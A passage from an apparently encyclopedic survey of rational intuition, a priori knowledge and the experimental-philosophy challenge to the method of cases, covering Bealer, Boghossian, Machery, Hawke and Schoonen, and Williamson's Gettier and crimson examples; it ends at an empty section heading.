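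The principles contain words such as "justified" and "evidence". Bealer says these words do not occur in natural science when it is written as economically as Quine wanted. He adds that Quineans cannot introduce them by definition, because they reject the notions of definition and synonymy. The principles therefore lie outside the only theory they allow anyone to accept. This is a serious objection to Quine's most austere position, but a less austere naturalist can answer it. Kornblith thinks biologists need the notion of knowledge to explain what animals do, and he could say much the same about evidence.

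Bealer has another argument that does not depend on how scientists would write out their theories. In *The Incoherence of Empiricism*, his symposium with P. F. Strawson, he points out that an empiricist must decide what counts as an observation, an explanation or a simple theory before she can apply her own method. Bealer thinks she relies on intuition to decide. If such intuitions are unreliable, their errors will carry over into her whole theory. She could compare sight with touch and discover that she misjudges shapes, but she could not discover that she is wrong about what counts as evidence, because she would need evidence to find out. If the intuitions are reliable, whatever makes them reliable should do the same for our intuition that intuitions are evidence, and empiricism is false.

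*Bursting Bealer's Bubble* (2020) objects that this assumes foundationalism, the view that justification begins with a privileged set of beliefs that support the others. Quine's inquirer can correct even her beliefs about evidence as she goes, like a sailor repairing his boat while afloat. The second half of the dilemma also has a gap, because a person might be good at telling observations from guesses and still be wrong about whether intuitions are evidence.

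Even if intuitions are evidence, we still need to explain why, and it is not enough that a source happens to be reliable. Bealer imagines a creature whose guesses about very difficult mathematics are always right because distant superior beings plant them in its mind. The creature does not know this, and its guesses give it no reason to believe anything. Bealer concludes that a basic source of evidence must have a necessary connection with truth, and he explains this connection by what it is to understand a concept.

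Suppose a woman uses her own word, "multigon", in her diary. She has applied it to pentagons, octagons and other many-sided figures, but has never considered whether it applies to triangles. The word has a definite meaning, which is either "closed figure with straight sides" or "closed figure with five or more straight sides". She now asks herself whether a triangle could be a multigon. Bealer says that if the word has the wider meaning, and she fully understands her concept and is thinking clearly, it will seem to her that a triangle could be one. If the word has the narrower meaning, it will seem to her under the same conditions that a triangle could not. If her intuition went the other way, we would conclude that she was confused or had not fully grasped the concept.

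Bealer generalizes from such cases to define full possession of a concept. It means understanding the concept in such a way that, with good enough thinking and a rich enough stock of other concepts, one's intuitions would lead to the truth about it, and further improvements in either would not change the verdict. He makes an exception for discoveries such as the composition of water, which intuition cannot supply.

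The definition makes the connection between intuition and truth necessary, but only for thinkers who meet these conditions. A person can have a concept without meeting them. A patient who says he has arthritis in his thigh has beliefs about arthritis, even though he does not know that it affects only joints. Bealer grants that actual people may fall short of the ideal, but says they come close to it on sufficiently elementary questions. He also describes the general reliability of simple intuitions about cases as one of the most impressive facts about human cognition. This claim is about actual people, and his definition does not guarantee it.

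### Boghossian on understanding

Boghossian wanted to explain a priori knowledge without a special faculty of intuition. In 1996 he distinguished two senses in which philosophers had used "analytic". In the first, a sentence is analytic if it is true entirely because of its meaning. He agrees with Quine that no sentence is analytic in this sense, since snow was either white or not white long before anyone could say so. In the second, *epistemic* sense, a sentence is analytic if understanding it is enough to justify a person in believing it. He thinks many sentences are analytic in this sense.

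"All vixens are female foxes" is a simple case, because anyone who understands "vixen" can turn the sentence into a truth of logic. But she must then be justified in using logic, a difficulty Quine raised in 1936. In *Epistemic Analyticity*, Boghossian (2003) tries to meet this difficulty for modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer "q" from "p" and "if p, then q". He thinks that someone who was never willing to reason this way would not have the concept *if*, so anyone who has the concept cannot be at fault for reasoning this way, even without an argument for the rule.

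This cannot hold for every concept, because people can invent bad ones. Arthur Prior made up the word "tonk" with two rules. One may infer "A tonk B" from any sentence A, and one may infer B from "A tonk B". Anyone who accepted both rules could infer "The moon is made of cheese" from "Grass is green". Michael Dummett's example was "boche", an abusive word for Germans. Its users infer that anyone German is boche and that anyone boche is cruel, but learning the word does not entitle them to think Germans are cruel.

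Boghossian answers that these concepts are defective because nobody can have them without accepting a particular claim about the world. Scientific concepts do not require this. A physicist can understand "neutrino" and doubt that there are any, because she only has to accept that *if* something behaves as the theory describes, it is a neutrino. He thinks people ought to use a cautious version like this whenever one is available. But *if* has no cautious version, since stating it would require *if*. People have no alternative to the ordinary concept, so they may reason with it.

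Wright (2023), in *On the Status and Sources of the A Priori*, finds this ingenious but doubts it goes far enough, because it shows at most that people are not irresponsible when they use modus ponens. A person can be blameless and still have no good reason to think her conclusions are true.

Boghossian himself came to think that understanding explains too little of our a priori knowledge. Wright reports Boghossian's example, "Torturing the innocent for pleasure is wrong". Someone with monstrous values could understand the word "wrong" and still deny the sentence. If we know without observation that the sentence is true, our knowledge must have a source other than understanding, which Boghossian now says is intuition. He had set out to avoid appealing to intuition, and his change of mind suggests that a theory based on understanding alone explains our knowledge of logic and definitions better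 than our knowledge of morality.

### Judging a fully described scenario

Frank Jackson and David Chalmers defend a more modest kind of armchair knowledge. No one can learn by reflection alone that water is H2O. But they hold that someone with the concept of water could work out which substance is water, without further observation, if she were given a complete description of a world in other terms. The description would include what fills the lakes, what comes out of the taps and what each liquid is made of. On their view, she therefore knows a priori that if the clear, drinkable liquid in the lakes and rivers around us is H2O, then water is H2O. If chemists had found a different compound there, she would have used the same concept to conclude that water is that compound.

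Most people cannot define knowledge, yet they can judge whether Smith has it in Gettier's case of the coins. Nimtz (2009), in *Conceptual Truth Defended*, treats reasoning about such scenarios as a form of conceptual analysis. Bealer also accepts conditional judgements of this sort, for example that if all the water on Earth is H2O, then a liquid of different composition on another planet is not water, however similar it looks.

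On this view, armchair knowledge is conditional because we can work out by reflection what verdict follows from a description, but we need observation to establish whether the description fits anything. We can judge by reflection that anyone in Smith's position in the Gettier case would lack knowledge, but not whether anyone has ever been in that position, or how often it happens. The part of Euclid's geometry that survived Einstein was likewise the conditional claim that any space satisfying the axioms also satisfies the theorems.

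The proposal has its own difficulties. A complete description of a world would be far too long for any human to read, so the claim concerns an idealised thinker. Philosophers' actual scenarios are about a paragraph long, and readers may fill in the missing details differently.

### Explaining the match with the facts

When someone sees a red tomato, light travels from it to her eyes, which helps explain why she is usually right about its colour. Numbers and necessary truths send out no light, so in 1973 Paul Benacerraf asked how anyone could know about them. He assumed that knowledge requires a causal connection, an assumption many philosophers later gave up. In the 1980s Hartry Field restated the problem without that assumption. Mathematicians' beliefs about numbers are mostly true, and unless this is an enormous coincidence, something must explain it. Field thought that if nothing could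 explain it even in principle, we should doubt those beliefs. The same problem arises for rational insight in general.

Rationalists sometimes reply that there is nothing to explain, because the facts in question could not have been different. But our beliefs about those facts could have been different, so we still need to explain why they are correct. If someone filled in a page of sums by throwing dice and got every one right, we would want to know how, even though 7 + 5 could not have been anything but 12.

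Schechter, in *The Theoretical Significance of the A Priori/A Posteriori Distinction*, separates the question of what justifies such beliefs from the question of how people manage to get them right. Boghossian explains justification but says less about truth. He admits that a person may have to *hold* a sentence true to mean what she does by it, and that this does not make the sentence true. BonJour would explain accuracy by the property's presence in the thought, but he left that part of his theory unfinished.

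Bealer gives the most complete reply. In his example, a woman who invented the word "multigon" judges whether triangles are multigons. Her verdict matches the facts without being caused by them, because if she had been disposed to judge differently in ideal conditions, she would have had a different concept. This is convincing for a word she made up herself, but less so for arithmetic or morality, where people usually think they could understand a question perfectly and still get it wrong. The connective "tonk" also shows that a perfectly definite pattern of use can lead to falsehoods.

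A rationalist can add an evolutionary explanation for the simplest cases. Natural selection may have favoured creatures that reason correctly about small numbers, since an animal that sees two lions enter a cave and one leave is in danger if it concludes that the cave is empty. Casullo recommends seeking this kind of empirical evidence. The explanation lends much less support to verdicts about Smith's coins or a nation organised like a brain, which made no difference to anyone's survival. The problem is mildest for the conditional claims of Jackson and Chalmers. If a concept's application depends on how its users would classify fully described cases, it is unsurprising that their classifications are mostly right.

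### Competent speakers who disagree

If understanding a sentence is enough to justify believing it, one might expect everyone who understands it to accept it. *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?* describes this as a strict link, meaning, for instance, that nobody has the concept *vixen* without assenting to the thought that vixens are female foxes. In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), Williamson argues that there are no such links, even for "Every vixen is a vixen".

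Williamson describes two men who reject the sentence. Peter thinks it is false, because he believes that "every vixen" implies that there are vixens, and he has read on the internet that foxes are a hoax by the secret services. Stephen's theory about vague words leads him to think that the sentence is neither true nor false, because some ancestors of modern foxes were borderline cases of foxes. Both men are wrong, and Peter is rather foolish, but they learned English in the normal way and talk about animals as other people do. Williamson sees no good reason to deny that they understand "every" and "vixen".

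Modus ponens has a real opponent in the logician Vann McGee. Before the 1980 American presidential election, polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, far behind. McGee considered this argument:

1. If a Republican wins, then if Reagan does not win, Anderson will.
2. A Republican will win.
3. So if Reagan does not win, Anderson will.

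People had good reason to believe both premises but not the conclusion, because if Reagan lost, Carter would almost certainly win. Most logicians think the problem lies in something other than modus ponens. Still, it would be absurd to say that McGee does not understand "if".

These cases are most damaging to Boghossian's account. He had said that people are blameless in making the inference because they cannot have the thought without being willing to make the inference, but McGee can have the thought and still be unwilling. In reply, Boghossian requires only a disposition to make the inference, which a theory can override, much as a person who recognizes an optical illusion resists the inclination to trust her eyes. Williamson answers that a speaker may eventually lose the disposition too and still understand the word.

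Wright thinks that Boghossian should not have accepted the demand for such a disposition. To grasp a concept is to know how to use it correctly, and a person can know this without being inclined to use it that way. Someone who knows how bigots use "boche" may have no inclination to use the word. Speakers should still follow the rules of their concepts unless they have a reason not to, so they do nothing wrong by following them. This preserves the claim that people may rely on modus ponens without first defending it, but it does not answer Wright's other question, why the inferences should lead to the truth.

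Peter and Stephen are less of a problem for BonJour and Bealer. BonJour does not hold that everyone who understands a claim must accept it. Bealer can say that "Every vixen is a vixen" still *seems* true to both men, although their theories stop them believing it, or that they would change their minds if they reasoned better. The second answer requires an independent way to tell good conditions for thinking from bad ones. Without one, a rationalist could always blame a dissenter's thinking, and no disagreement could count against her.

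### What reflection leaves open

If any of these theories is right, reflection can justify claims about what is possible, what is necessary and what follows from what. The theories do not cover claims about what usually happens. According to Bealer, rational intuitions present things as necessary, so they do not cover whether it is risky to walk alone on unlit streets or unwise to build on a flood plain. People call such beliefs common sense, but they learn them from experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* contrasts "All vixens are female", which reflection can justify, with "All vixens are cunning", which it cannot.

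BonJour does think a priori reasoning bears on likelihood in one way. In *The justification of induction*, a chapter of his 1998 book, he concedes that if insight covered only examples like red and green, it would explain almost nothing about how people reason beyond what they observe. He therefore argues that some links between evidence and conclusion are a priori. If a river has flooded in 30 of the past 100 years and nothing relevant has changed, we might know by reflection that a flood next year is a serious possibility, though we would still need the records to know how often it has flooded.

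## The argument from varying judgements to unreliable methods

Experiments can test Bealer's claim that people's simple intuitions about cases are generally reliable. In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported that students with East Asian backgrounds were much less likely than Western students to deny that the believer in a Gettier case knows. Later studies failed to reproduce this result, but experimenters have reported that judgements about other cases depend on the reader's culture, her mood, or which case she read first.

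Mortensen and Nagel (2014), in *Armchair-friendly Experimental Philosophy*, quote the drastic conclusion that Stich drew. He said that philosophers who rely on intuitions are betting that people in different cultures agree, and that if they lose the bet, much past and present philosophy "belongs in the rubbish bin". Of the more than 400 experimental philosophy papers from 2009 to 2013 that Knobe analysed, only 1.1% concluded that intuitions are unreliable as evidence. But the argument in those few papers is a problem for anyone who uses the method of cases:

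1. Case judgements vary with factors that have no bearing on whether they are true.
2. A source that varies in this way is unreliable.
3. Philosophers should not use an unreliable source without correcting its errors.
4. So philosophers should not use case judgements without correcting their errors.

Only experiments can establish line 1. Line 2 is plausible because a source's own results can show that it is faulty. If a bathroom scale showed a different weight whenever its owner changed the colour of her shirt, she could tell that it was faulty without knowing her true weight. Line 3 leaves open whether philosophers can correct the errors, and the critics disagree about this. Weinberg wants to reform the method of cases, while Machery thinks reform is unlikely to work.

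### How much error a shift proves

Suppose researchers divide people at random into two equal groups and ask both groups whether a character in a story knows something. Each group gets the same facts in different wording. In one group 70% say yes, and in the other 40% do, so overall 55% say yes and 45% say no. At least 45% of the answers are therefore wrong, since 45% are wrong if the right answer is yes and 55% are wrong if it is no.

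In general, for two equal groups and a question with one right answer,

smallest possible share of wrong answers = average yes or average no, whichever is lower.

The 30-point shift on its own guarantees much less error. It implies that at least 30 in every 100 people would say yes to one version and no to the other, and each of them would be wrong about one of the two. On average, then, at least 15 in every 100 answers are wrong. The error could be this low if everyone said yes to one version and 70% said yes to the other. Hawke and Schoonen (2020), in *Are Gettier cases disturbing?*, use the figures in the last two rows of this table to show that the size of a shift is a poor measure of unreliability.

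| Yes in group A | Yes in group B | Shift | Average yes | Smallest possible share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | 30 points | 55% | 45% |
| 100% | 70% | 30 points | 85% | 15% |
| 52% | 48% | 4 points | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, the two groups answer almost alike, yet half of all the answers are wrong. Disagreement within groups can therefore be stronger evidence of error than disagreement between them. Machery allows for this. As Hawke and Schoonen explain, he calls a judgement unreliable only if the shift is large by psychologists' standards and the answers from all the groups together come close to an even split.

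Unlike disagreement within a group, a shift in judgements reveals a cause of error. Philosophers who grew up in the same culture, and who met the cases in the same order as students, might agree only because the same irrelevant factor influenced them all. Their agreement would then be weak evidence that they are right. The figures also give only a minimum error rate. When 85% of people say yes, either 15% or 85% of them are wrong, and counting the answers cannot show which.

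The calculation assumes that there is a right answer. The Brains Blog's *The Reliability of Case Judgments* argues that if judgements about a case stay unstable whatever anyone does, there may be no fact about whether the case is an example of knowledge, or of whatever else the philosopher is studying. People who answer differently would then not be mistaken. This only partly defends the method, because a case with no right answer cannot refute a theory.

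### Weinberg on errors that nobody can catch

Every source of evidence sometimes misleads, so Weinberg thinks what matters is whether people can detect and correct its errors. In 2007 he called a source *hopeful* if they can. Sight is hopeful because, for example, a driver who cannot read a road sign in fog knows that she cannot and can look again when she is closer. But someone who misjudges a case because of the story she read before it may notice nothing wrong, and it is not obvious how she could check. Weinberg's *The Methodological Necessity of Experimental Philosophy* argues that the standard tools of analytic philosophy cannot deal with such biases, and that philosophers need methods from the sciences.

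Even a fairly reliable source of judgements might be a problem. Suppose that each of a philosopher's judgements about cases has a 90% chance of being right, and that she tests a true theory on 20 cases. If her errors are independent, the chance that she makes at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If she gives up any theory that conflicts with one of her judgements, she will probably reject the true theory. Philosophers who weigh judgements against one another and against a theory's other merits run less risk of this, but they still need some idea of which judgements to distrust.

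*Some hope for intuitions* (2010) replies that a source can provide evidence without being hopeful, and that if intuitions are reliable they come close to being hopeful anyway. The second claim has some support. Hawke and Schoonen cite studies by Jennifer Cole Wright which suggest that ordinary people can tell when their judgements about knowledge are unstable. Mortensen and Nagel add that philosophers already have ways of finding mistakes, such as arguing with colleagues and checking whether a set of judgements is consistent. These checks should catch many errors, but not a bias that all the colleagues share and that affects their judgements consistently.

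### Machery's three arguments

Machery admits in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* that the effects experimenters find are rarely very large, though he points out that several small ones can combine. He also accepts that judgements about the Gettier case do not seem to vary by culture or gender. But he says that very few cases show neither demographic differences nor effects of presentation.

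His main argument, which he calls *Unreliability*, generalises from the cases experimenters have examined. He says that most of these produce unreliable judgements. The examined cases are also typical and famous, and philosophers model new cases on them, so most other philosophical cases are probably no better. He concludes that philosophers should suspend judgement about any case that is not a known exception. Hawke and Schoonen quote his comparison with eggs. If people find salmonella in some eggs, they stop eating that brand, even though they do not know every egg is bad.

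His other two arguments start from differences between groups of people and together form a dilemma. Either the groups really disagree about the case, or they use words differently.

Machery argues that if the two groups really disagree, neither is better placed to judge, so a philosopher who insists on her own verdict is being dogmatic. He calls this argument *Dogmatism*. It assumes that philosophers judge cases no better than other people, which defenders of their expertise deny. It also conflicts with a popular view in epistemology, that a person may sometimes keep her opinion when someone equally well placed disagrees. Machery answers that even supporters of this view allow exceptions, and that philosophical cases are among them. Dixon (2024), in *X-Phi within its proper bounds*, objects that philosophers also disagree about whether people ought to suspend judgement when their equals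 disagree, so anyone who follows that rule seems bound to suspend judgement about the rule itself.

If the groups use words differently, they are talking about different things. Machery argues that, in that case, philosophers have no good reason to study the thing they happen to talk about and ignore the other. He calls this argument *Parochialism*.

*What is the experimentalist challenge to the method of cases?* (2025) presents a more recent version of the critics' case. It treats the method as a way of testing hypotheses with a special modal force, such as claims about what knowledge must be, and argues that unstable judgements are an obstacle to showing that such tests are rational. Defenders of the method therefore have to explain how to remove the obstacle, and the paper maintains that they have not yet done so. This version does not depend on an estimate of how many answers are wrong,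 but it establishes less than a proof that the method is unreliable, because a method may work even though nobody has shown that it does.

### Why philosophical cases might be especially misleading

Machery thinks people are good at telling knowledge from ignorance and right from wrong in everyday life, so he needs to explain why they would do worse with philosophers' examples.

He attributes this to what he calls disturbing properties, which the examples tend to have. They describe unusual situations, which people have had little practice in judging. They also separate features that normally go together, and they mix relevant facts with irrelevant narrative details that may influence a reader's response.

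One good example is Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which would give its users a lifetime of pleasant experiences that they would mistake for real life. If only pleasure made a life good, life in the machine would be very good. Many philosophers judge that it would be worse than a real life with similar experiences, and so reject the view that only pleasure makes a life good. But in ordinary life people usually get pleasure from things such as friendship and success, so they rarely have to judge the value of pleasure by itself. Dixon describes a study by Felipe De Brigard in which participants imagined that they were already in the machine, and many did not want to leave. Some of the reluctance to enter the machine may therefore come from a preference for the life one already has.

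Philosophers cannot easily avoid such examples, because competing theories often agree about everyday situations and only a strange case can show which is right. Machery compares this with science, where researchers create artificial conditions because two theories seldom make different predictions about situations that occur naturally. But a physicist can usually test her instruments separately before relying on them in a new experiment, and it is harder to see how a philosopher could test her own judgement in this way.

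Hawke and Schoonen think this explanation does not fit ordinary Gettier cases. In one case that experimenters often use, Paul's wife, Mary Jones, is late home from work. He phones a hospital and learns that it has admitted a Mary Jones after a car crash. The patient is another Mary Jones, but Paul's wife has had a heart attack and is in a different hospital, so his belief that she is in hospital is true. Most people judge that he does not know this.

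Although the case is unusual and separates truth and justification from the kind of link to the facts that knowledge normally involves, Hawke and Schoonen point out that it consists of two simple parts. In the first, Paul hears about the wrong woman, so he learns nothing about his wife. People make this kind of judgement whenever two speakers are at cross purposes, as when Ann asks whether Carol eats meat and Bob answers about a different Carol. In the second, Paul's wife is in another hospital, which makes his belief true. Each part is easy to judge, and combining them does not seem to make either judgement less trustworthy.

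Hawke and Schoonen also apply the calculation about error to real figures. In a study by Machery and colleagues, 85% of participants said that Paul only thinks he knows, and 63% gave the corresponding answer about someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock. These figures average 74%, so if both questions have the same right answer, as few as 26% of the answers may be wrong. Hawke and Schoonen regard this as considerable agreement, and they doubt that the two stories are similar enough for the difference to count as an effect of wording.

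They therefore reject Machery's advice to throw out the whole brand of eggs. When an insecticide got into Dutch eggs in 2017, the authorities published the serial numbers of the suspect batches, so people could keep eating the rest. Philosophers can similarly keep using plain cases like Paul's and suspend judgement about exotic ones, such as those involving evil demons or "zombies" (creatures that behave like us but have no experiences). This compromise is sensible, but the most ambitious philosophical theories concern every possible situation, and testing them may require exotic cases. Philosophers also cannot always recognise a misleading case by reading it, because irrelevant details can influence them without their noticing.

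### Whether the argument spreads to all judgement

Jennifer Nado's *How To Think About Philosophical Methodology* reviews the main objections to the critics. Williamson objects that there is no special faculty of intuition for them to attack. When people judge that Smith does not know who will get the job, they use the same ability as when they judge that a new colleague does not know where the printer is. If the critics distrust that ability, they will have to distrust most of what people believe. Sosa argues similarly that the faults experimenters have found in intuition do not seem much worse than those of eyesight, and nobody concludes from those that we should stop trusting our eyes.

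Weinberg can reply to Sosa that people are good at noticing and correcting mistakes of eyesight. Machery needs a different reply to Williamson, because he agrees that case judgements are ordinary judgements. He argues that an ordinary skill can fail in unusual conditions, much as a good driver can lose control on ice. This keeps his argument from extending to everyday judgements. But it also leaves him with little reason to doubt judgements about a philosophical case that resembles everyday life, as Hawke and Schoonen say Paul's does.

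Nado thinks the critics should stop making claims about intuition as a whole. Evidence that emotions distort some moral judgements is no reason to distrust judgements about logic, which may depend on different psychological processes. A critic who attacks only the kinds of judgement that experiments have shown to be biased does not threaten all human knowledge. Nado concedes that a smaller problem remains, because someone who rejects verdicts on Gettier cases on the grounds that they vary with culture may also have to reject ordinary judgements of the same kind, such as the judgement that a certain politician knows little about foreign policy.

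### Whether the argument undermines itself

Bealer accused Quine's followers of relying on principles that their own theory rules out. Dixon makes a similar accusation against Machery, whose main argument relies on the premise that unreliable judgements are "severely deficient from an epistemic point of view". Dixon asks how Machery could know this. Most epistemologists would agree with Machery, but only because they think reliability is necessary for knowledge or justification. That is a claim about what must be so, supported by considering cases, and Machery tells philosophers to give up claims and cases of this sort. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri (2023), in *Challenges for an experimentalist's skepticism about cases*, also argue that his criticism is self-defeating, because it is as ambitious as the theories he criticises.

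Machery might instead rely on everyday examples. He points out, for instance, that it would be foolish to decide what to believe by tossing a coin. Dixon replies that other everyday examples suggest the opposite. A singer who can name a note by ear 45% of the time is unreliable, but her ability is rare, and it seems odd to call her judgements severely deficient.

Dixon also cites an experiment by John Turri in which participants read about Alvin, who is very unreliable at remembering directions. A friend tells him how to get to a pharmacy, and at the intersection he correctly turns right. Most participants (77%) said that Alvin knew he should turn right. If most people think unreliable judgements can be knowledge, Machery cannot treat his premise as obvious. He also cannot easily dismiss Turri's result, since his own argument depends on studies of the same kind.

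These examples show that "severely deficient" is a vague phrase, but they are weaker objections to the practical advice behind it. A piano tuner should not rely on the singer, however gifted she is, and a passenger who has seen Alvin find one pharmacy would be unwise to trust his memory on the next trip. People learn from experience what happens when they rely on poor sources, without needing a theory of what knowledge must be. A Quinean would agree, since Quine thought that advice about forming beliefs is a kind of engineering. Dixon insists that Machery's premise has to hold without exception, because otherwise Machery's conclusion might not cover some unreliable judgements about cases. But someone can have good reason to stop relying on a method that usually fails, even if it occasionally does no harm.

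The objection is more serious for Machery's further claim that we cannot answer questions such as whether everything is physical. To defend that claim, he has to argue that no other method could answer them, which is itself an ambitious philosophical conclusion.

Nado's narrower criticisms mostly avoid self-defeat, because a critic can use judgements about evidence to criticise judgements about morality without contradicting herself. Dixon accepts that such criticisms might avoid it, but thinks they would then threaten very little, showing only that philosophers, in Sosa's words, "have to be careful in how we use intuitions". Yet if Weinberg is right that philosophers cannot detect some of their errors by reflection, being careful will sometimes require an experiment.

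### People who answer different questions

An American may say that a football is oval and an English person that it is round, and both can be right because they mean different balls. Sosa suggested that some of the differences experimenters report are of this kind. Two groups might apply different standards to the word "know", or fill in the missing details of a story differently. If so, the two groups in the earlier example were answering different questions, and the gap between 70% and 40% does not prove that anyone made a mistake.

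This explanation is most plausible for people who speak different languages or grew up in different cultures. It is harder to believe that someone means something else by "know" because she has just read another story. The first story might change how she imagines the second, but a defender of the method would need evidence that it does.

Machery's argument from parochialism is meant to show that the critics' challenge succeeds even if the disagreement is only verbal. Suppose that one group is talking about causation and the other about something slightly different, which he calls causation*. He argues that philosophers have no reason to think that causation is more useful for their purposes than causation*, and so they should find out about causation* before they theorise further about causation. Comparing the two would be interesting, but it is not clear why philosophers have to stop theorising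 about causation in the meantime. A botanist who learns that another culture classifies plants differently can keep using her own system even if she also wants to study theirs.

Machery also has to choose how to interpret each difference between groups, because the same answers cannot support both *Unreliability* and *Parochialism*. If the groups mean different things, both may be judging accurately, and the difference is not evidence that their judgements are unreliable.

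### What the critics would have philosophers do

Mortensen and Nagel call Joshua Alexander and Weinberg's view "restrictionism". On this view, philosophers may use as evidence only intuitions that empirical work has shown to be stable and trustworthy, and anyone who uses an intuition must show that it meets this standard. In his own paper on the need for experiments, Weinberg is less strict and says that philosophers do not have to certify every intuition before they appeal to it. Weinberg and Alexander (2020) think that Machery is wrong to make reliability the central issue, and they would improve the method of cases instead of abandoning it. A philosopher who followed their advice might test several versions of a case, in different orders and wordings, to see whether people's judgements stay the same.

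In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, Machery would give up most uses of cases and the questions that philosophers cannot answer without them. One of these questions is whether causation reduces to facts about what would have happened otherwise. He would keep work that does not depend on knowing what is true in every possible situation, such as political philosophy about societies that fall short of the ideal.

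He also wants philosophers to keep analysing concepts, but as a partly experimental study of the beliefs that come to mind by default when people think about something. One purpose of this work is to find concepts that lead people to false conclusions, and his main example is the everyday concept of innateness. Suppose people call a trait innate because every member of a species has it, and then infer that upbringing cannot change it. Experiments can show whether people reason like this, and biologists can say how often the inference is wrong. If it is often wrong, philosophers can propose a better concept, and further experiments can show how close the new concept is to the old one.

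## Williamson's defence of armchair judgement as ordinary skill

In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), Williamson explains what philosophers do when they judge imagined cases through the example of a hiker who sees a rock slide down a mountainside and lodge in a bush. She wonders where the rock would have gone if the bush had not been there, pictures it bouncing on down the slope, and concludes that it would have landed in the lake. Her imagination is guided by what she has picked up about rocks and slopes. She runs no experiment, and she may not know the laws of physics. People need this ability all the time. Williamson (2024) points out in *Is the A Priori/A Posteriori Distinction Superficial?* that anyone making a decision has to imagine taking an option and think through what would happen.

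On his account, a reader of Gettier's story does the same thing. She supposes that someone is in Smith's position and judges that, in that case, he would not know. She does not need BonJour's rational insight or Bealer's intellectual seemings, because she can already tell who knows what among the people around her and applies the same ability to an imagined person. This is why Williamson thinks that anyone who distrusts such judgements will end up distrusting judgement in general.

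### The Gettier argument in symbols

Let G(x, p) mean that x stands to the claim p as Smith stands to the claim about the coins. Let J(x, p) mean that x has a justified true belief in p, and K(x, p) that x knows p. The symbol ◇ means "possibly", ∃ "there is", ∀ "for every", ∧ "and", and ¬ "not". A plain arrow means "if ... then", and □→ means "if it were the case that ..., it would be the case that ...". Philosophers call a conditional of this last kind a *counterfactual*. Williamson's version of the argument is:

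1. Someone could be in Smith's position.
 ◇∃x∃p G(x, p)
2. If someone were in Smith's position, anyone in that position would have a justified true belief without knowledge.
 ∃x∃p G(x, p) □→ ∀x∀p [G(x, p) → (J(x, p) ∧ ¬K(x, p))]
3. So there could be a justified true belief that is not knowledge.
 ◇∃x∃p [J(x, p) ∧ ¬K(x, p)]

On the standard account, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed, a counterfactual is true if its second part is true in the possible situations where its first part is true and which otherwise differ least from the actual one. By line 1, there are possible situations with someone in Smith's position. By line 2, in the ones most like ours, that person has a justified true belief without knowledge. So such a belief is possible.

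The verdict is false if it is meant to cover *every* possible person in Smith's position, because Gettier leaves many details unstated and some ways of filling them in would make the verdict wrong. When we judge the counterfactual version, we set most abnormal details aside, much as the hiker ignores the possibility that a passing eagle will catch the rock.

It does not set all of them aside. Suppose that, unknown to any philosopher, a real job applicant fits Gettier's description exactly but also has excellent separate evidence, so that he does know. No situation is more like the actual one than itself, so this applicant makes line 2 false. Yet Gettier's refutation hardly seems to depend on whether such an applicant exists. Williamson accepts that the argument as stated would then fail, and says that a philosopher who learned of the applicant could add a detail to the story to exclude him.

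Jonathan Ichikawa and Benjamin Jarvis prefer to treat the story as a short piece of fiction. Readers of a detective novel assume that the detective has two arms even if the author never says so, and readers of Gettier similarly assume that Smith has no secret evidence. The verdict then concerns only people who fit everything in the fiction, including what readers properly assume, so Ichikawa and Jarvis can say that it holds necessarily. Malmgren's weaker claim also avoids the problem, because it requires only that the verdict be right on one possible way of filling in the story.

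All of these repairs leave the definition of knowledge refuted, but Williamson's makes the verdict contingent, and a rationalist will prefer one that does not.

Williamson explains knowledge of possibility, as in line 1, in the same way. He argues that a claim A is possible exactly when supposing it would not lead to a contradiction. With ⊥ for a contradiction,

◇A if and only if ¬(A □→ ⊥).

So to find out whether something is possible, we can suppose it and see what follows. But what follows depends on which facts we hold fixed. Supposing that Hesperus is not Phosphorus leads to a contradiction only if we hold fixed that both are Venus. The hiker, however, must not hold fixed that there is a bush on the slope. Williamson thinks people hold the right facts fixed when they imagine, including facts about what a thing fundamentally is. A critic can ask how people know which facts to hold fixed,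 since knowing this looks much like the knowledge of necessity that Williamson set out to explain.

### Crimson things and red books

If experience shapes the skill, it is unclear whether the resulting knowledge is a priori or a posteriori. Williamson thinks the answer matters little. He accepts that there is a distinction, because people who learn it from a few examples go on to agree about new ones. But he compares it to the distinction between red bicycles and all others, which we can draw correctly even though painting a red bicycle green changes nothing important about it.

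Williamson argued for this in 2013 with the sentences "All crimson things are red" and "All recent volumes of *Who's Who* are red". (*Who's Who* is a British directory of prominent people.) Philosophers usually count knowledge of the first as a priori and knowledge of the second as a posteriori.

Melis and Wright quote Williamson's argument at length in *Williamsonian Scepticism about the A Priori*. A man called Norman learned the words "crimson" and "red" separately, from samples, and became good at applying both. Nobody taught him how the two colours are related. When someone asks him whether all crimson things are red, he imagines something crimson, judges in imagination that it is red, and says yes. He does not look at anything crimson or recall any particular crimson thing. Williamson thinks that if Norman is skilful enough, he now knows the answer.

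Norman has also become good at recognising recent volumes of *Who's Who*. When someone asks whether they are all red, he imagines one, judges that it is red, and again says yes without recalling any particular volume. According to Williamson, he knows this too, and by almost exactly the same process. If only one of these pieces of knowledge is a priori, the distinction between a priori and a posteriori does not seem to mark an important difference between ways of knowing.

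Rationalists allow that experience may be needed to supply concepts, as long as it does not supply evidence. Williamson argues that experience can also play a role between these two. In his example, Norbert understands "crimson" and "red" and usually applies them correctly to things he sees, but he has had less practice than Norman and cannot imagine crimson well enough to answer the question. Norbert has the concepts, so Norman's additional experience must have done more than supply them. Williamson says it trained Norman's imagination but did not serve as evidence, because Norman did not rely on any past observation.

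Melis and Wright show that a rationalist cannot simply reclassify one of the examples. If knowledge from a trained imagination is a priori, then Norman knows the colour of a reference book a priori, which is hard to believe. If it is a posteriori, then far less knowledge is a priori. For example, many people learn that a cube has twelve edges by picturing one and counting, and their knowledge would no longer qualify. A rationalist therefore has to find a difference between Norman's two pieces of knowledge.

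### What one imagined example can justify

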